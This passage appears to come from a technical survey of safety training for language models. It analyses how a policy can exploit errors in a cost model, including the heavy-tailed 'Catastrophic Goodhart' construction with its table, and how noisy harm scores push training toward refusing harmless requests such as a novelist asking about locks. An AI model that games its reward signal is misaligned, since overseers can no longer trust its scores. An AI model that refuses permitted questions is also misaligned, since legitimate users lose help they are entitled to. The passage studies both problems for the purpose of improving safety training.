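All these methods optimise against a score that is sometimes wrong, and optimisation favours answers whose harm the score underestimates. Suppose the true costs of possible answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cost model's errors are independent of the true costs and follow a bell curve of the same width. If a system generates 100 answers and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, that answer will look about 3.5 points safer than a typical one but will be only 1.8 points safer. With a less accurate cost model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, the chosen answer will look 5.6 points safer but will be only 1.1 points safer.

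Pandit and colleagues use this kind of selection after training. Their system generates ten answers and picks the one with the best penalised score. More than 90% of the selected answers were safe, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF. In their analysis, generating more answers can eventually stop helping when the scores contain errors.

Adjusting the penalty multiplier during training doesn't protect against errors in the harm scores, because the adjustments depend on those same scores. If the cost model underrates harm by 1 point on average, the multiplier stops rising when the true average is still 1 point over the limit. Tests that score answers with the cost model used in training, as Chittepu and colleagues' did on ordinary prompts, can miss the problem for the same reason. Dai and colleagues had people label the final answers and retrained the cost model in each round on answers from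 the current language model, which could reveal errors that training had begun to exploit. Their cost model's accuracy on safety labels fell from 96% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, after researchers had added prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers usually rely on the closeness term to stop a language model from exploiting errors in its reward. This term, weighted by β, penalises the trained model's divergence from the starting model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that this can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target score and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit without being any better than the starting model.

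Suppose the cost model underrates an answer from the starting model by more than t points with probability q = 1/t². A policy could give such answers with probability p = 1/√t and otherwise behave exactly like the starting model. Its divergence from the starting model is then approximately p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

| Underrated by at least | How often originally | How often now | Apparent drop in average cost | Divergence |
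|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the model behaves as it did before training in 999 answers out of 1,000, and its average cost appears to have fallen by 1,000 points. It would therefore meet a limit on average cost such as Safe RLHF's. This would not happen with thin-tailed errors, because answers whose cost is extremely underestimated are so rare that giving them often enough to lower the average much causes a large divergence from the original model.

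The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have thin tails, so the theorem is a warning about scores that developers might use later. Scores between 0 and 1, like those of Pandit and colleagues and of OpenAI, avoid the problem because no error can exceed 1. However, as with clipped crash severities, the worst answers all receive the same score.

A different defence is to assume that the score is wrong and train for the worst case. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy to minimise a cost while an opponent changes the cost function, within a permitted range, to make the policy's cost as high as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning is a special case in which the opponent chooses the Lagrange multiplier. The designer has to choose a range wide enough to include the cost model's real error, but not so wide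 that the policy is trained against errors the model never makes.

### When raters disagree

Some of a cost model's apparent error comes from disagreement among the people who rated its training data. Dai and colleagues' raters agreed on 67% of safety judgements. If every judgement were equally contentious, each rater would side with the majority about 79% of the time, and no model could predict individual judgements more accurately than that. The cost model trained on these judgements picked the more harmful of two answers 74% to 76% of the time, so a larger network might not have done much better.

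The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement as random noise around a shared opinion. Suppose 60% of raters consider an answer harmless, and the other 40%, who belong to the group it describes, consider it seriously harmful. Its harm score would be log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, just on the safe side of zero. An answer that everyone finds borderline, and that each rater labels unsafe 40% of the time, gets the same score. Developers could distinguish the two cases if they recorded who gave each label, but not from the score alone.

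Different raters or instructions would move the zero point. Pandit and colleagues told their labellers to mark as unsafe any information that could assist misuse, whatever the user seemed to want. That rule probably makes labels more consistent, but it settles a value judgement about dual-use information before training starts.

### Over-refusal

Overestimating harm also hurts people with harmless questions. Suppose a novelist asks how to pick a lock, a useful answer earns a reward of 3, a refusal earns 0.5, and both have a true cost of −1. Subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, with λ = 2, gives the useful answer a score of 5 and the refusal 2.5. If the cost model reacts to the word "lock" and gives the useful answer a cost of 0.8, its score drops to 1.4 and training favours the refusal. This error of 1.8 in the cost lowers the score by 3.6 when λ is 2 and by 18 when λ is 10, so a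 designer who responds to a noisy cost model by raising λ will also get more refusals.

Researchers measure sensitivity to keywords with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. Pandit and colleagues used it to test whether cost models recognise correct behaviour. On answers from a Safe RLHF model, human judges counted 221 correct answers to harmless prompts and 179 correct refusals of harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues' cost model classified 225 and 187 as correct, while Safe RLHF's classified 18 and 14. Safe RLHF's cost model marked nearly all refusals as unsafe, which is a more basic fault than sensitivity to keywords, though a mismatch in scale or threshold between the two systems might explain part of the result.

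OpenAI's reward reduces the damage from over-refusal by giving the model an option between complying and refusing. In the controlled comparison on biological-risk prompts, some of them harmless, safety was equal and helpfulness was about half a point higher on the four-point scale. A user with a legitimate question about a virus at least gets an overview, though a researcher who needs the details still doesn't get them.

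A company can also limit refusals. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this after training, with a filter that withholds an answer when its harm score exceeds a threshold. If each withheld answer counts as 1 and the limit is an average of 0.05 per answer, the filter uses a sample to estimate the lowest threshold that withholds no more than 5% of answers. The company then knows roughly how often its chatbot will refuse, but not how much harm gets through, because that depends on the scores. If the scores overrate the harm in fiction about burglary, some of the withheld 5% will be harmless answers to novelists, and an equal number of harmful answers will reach users in their place.
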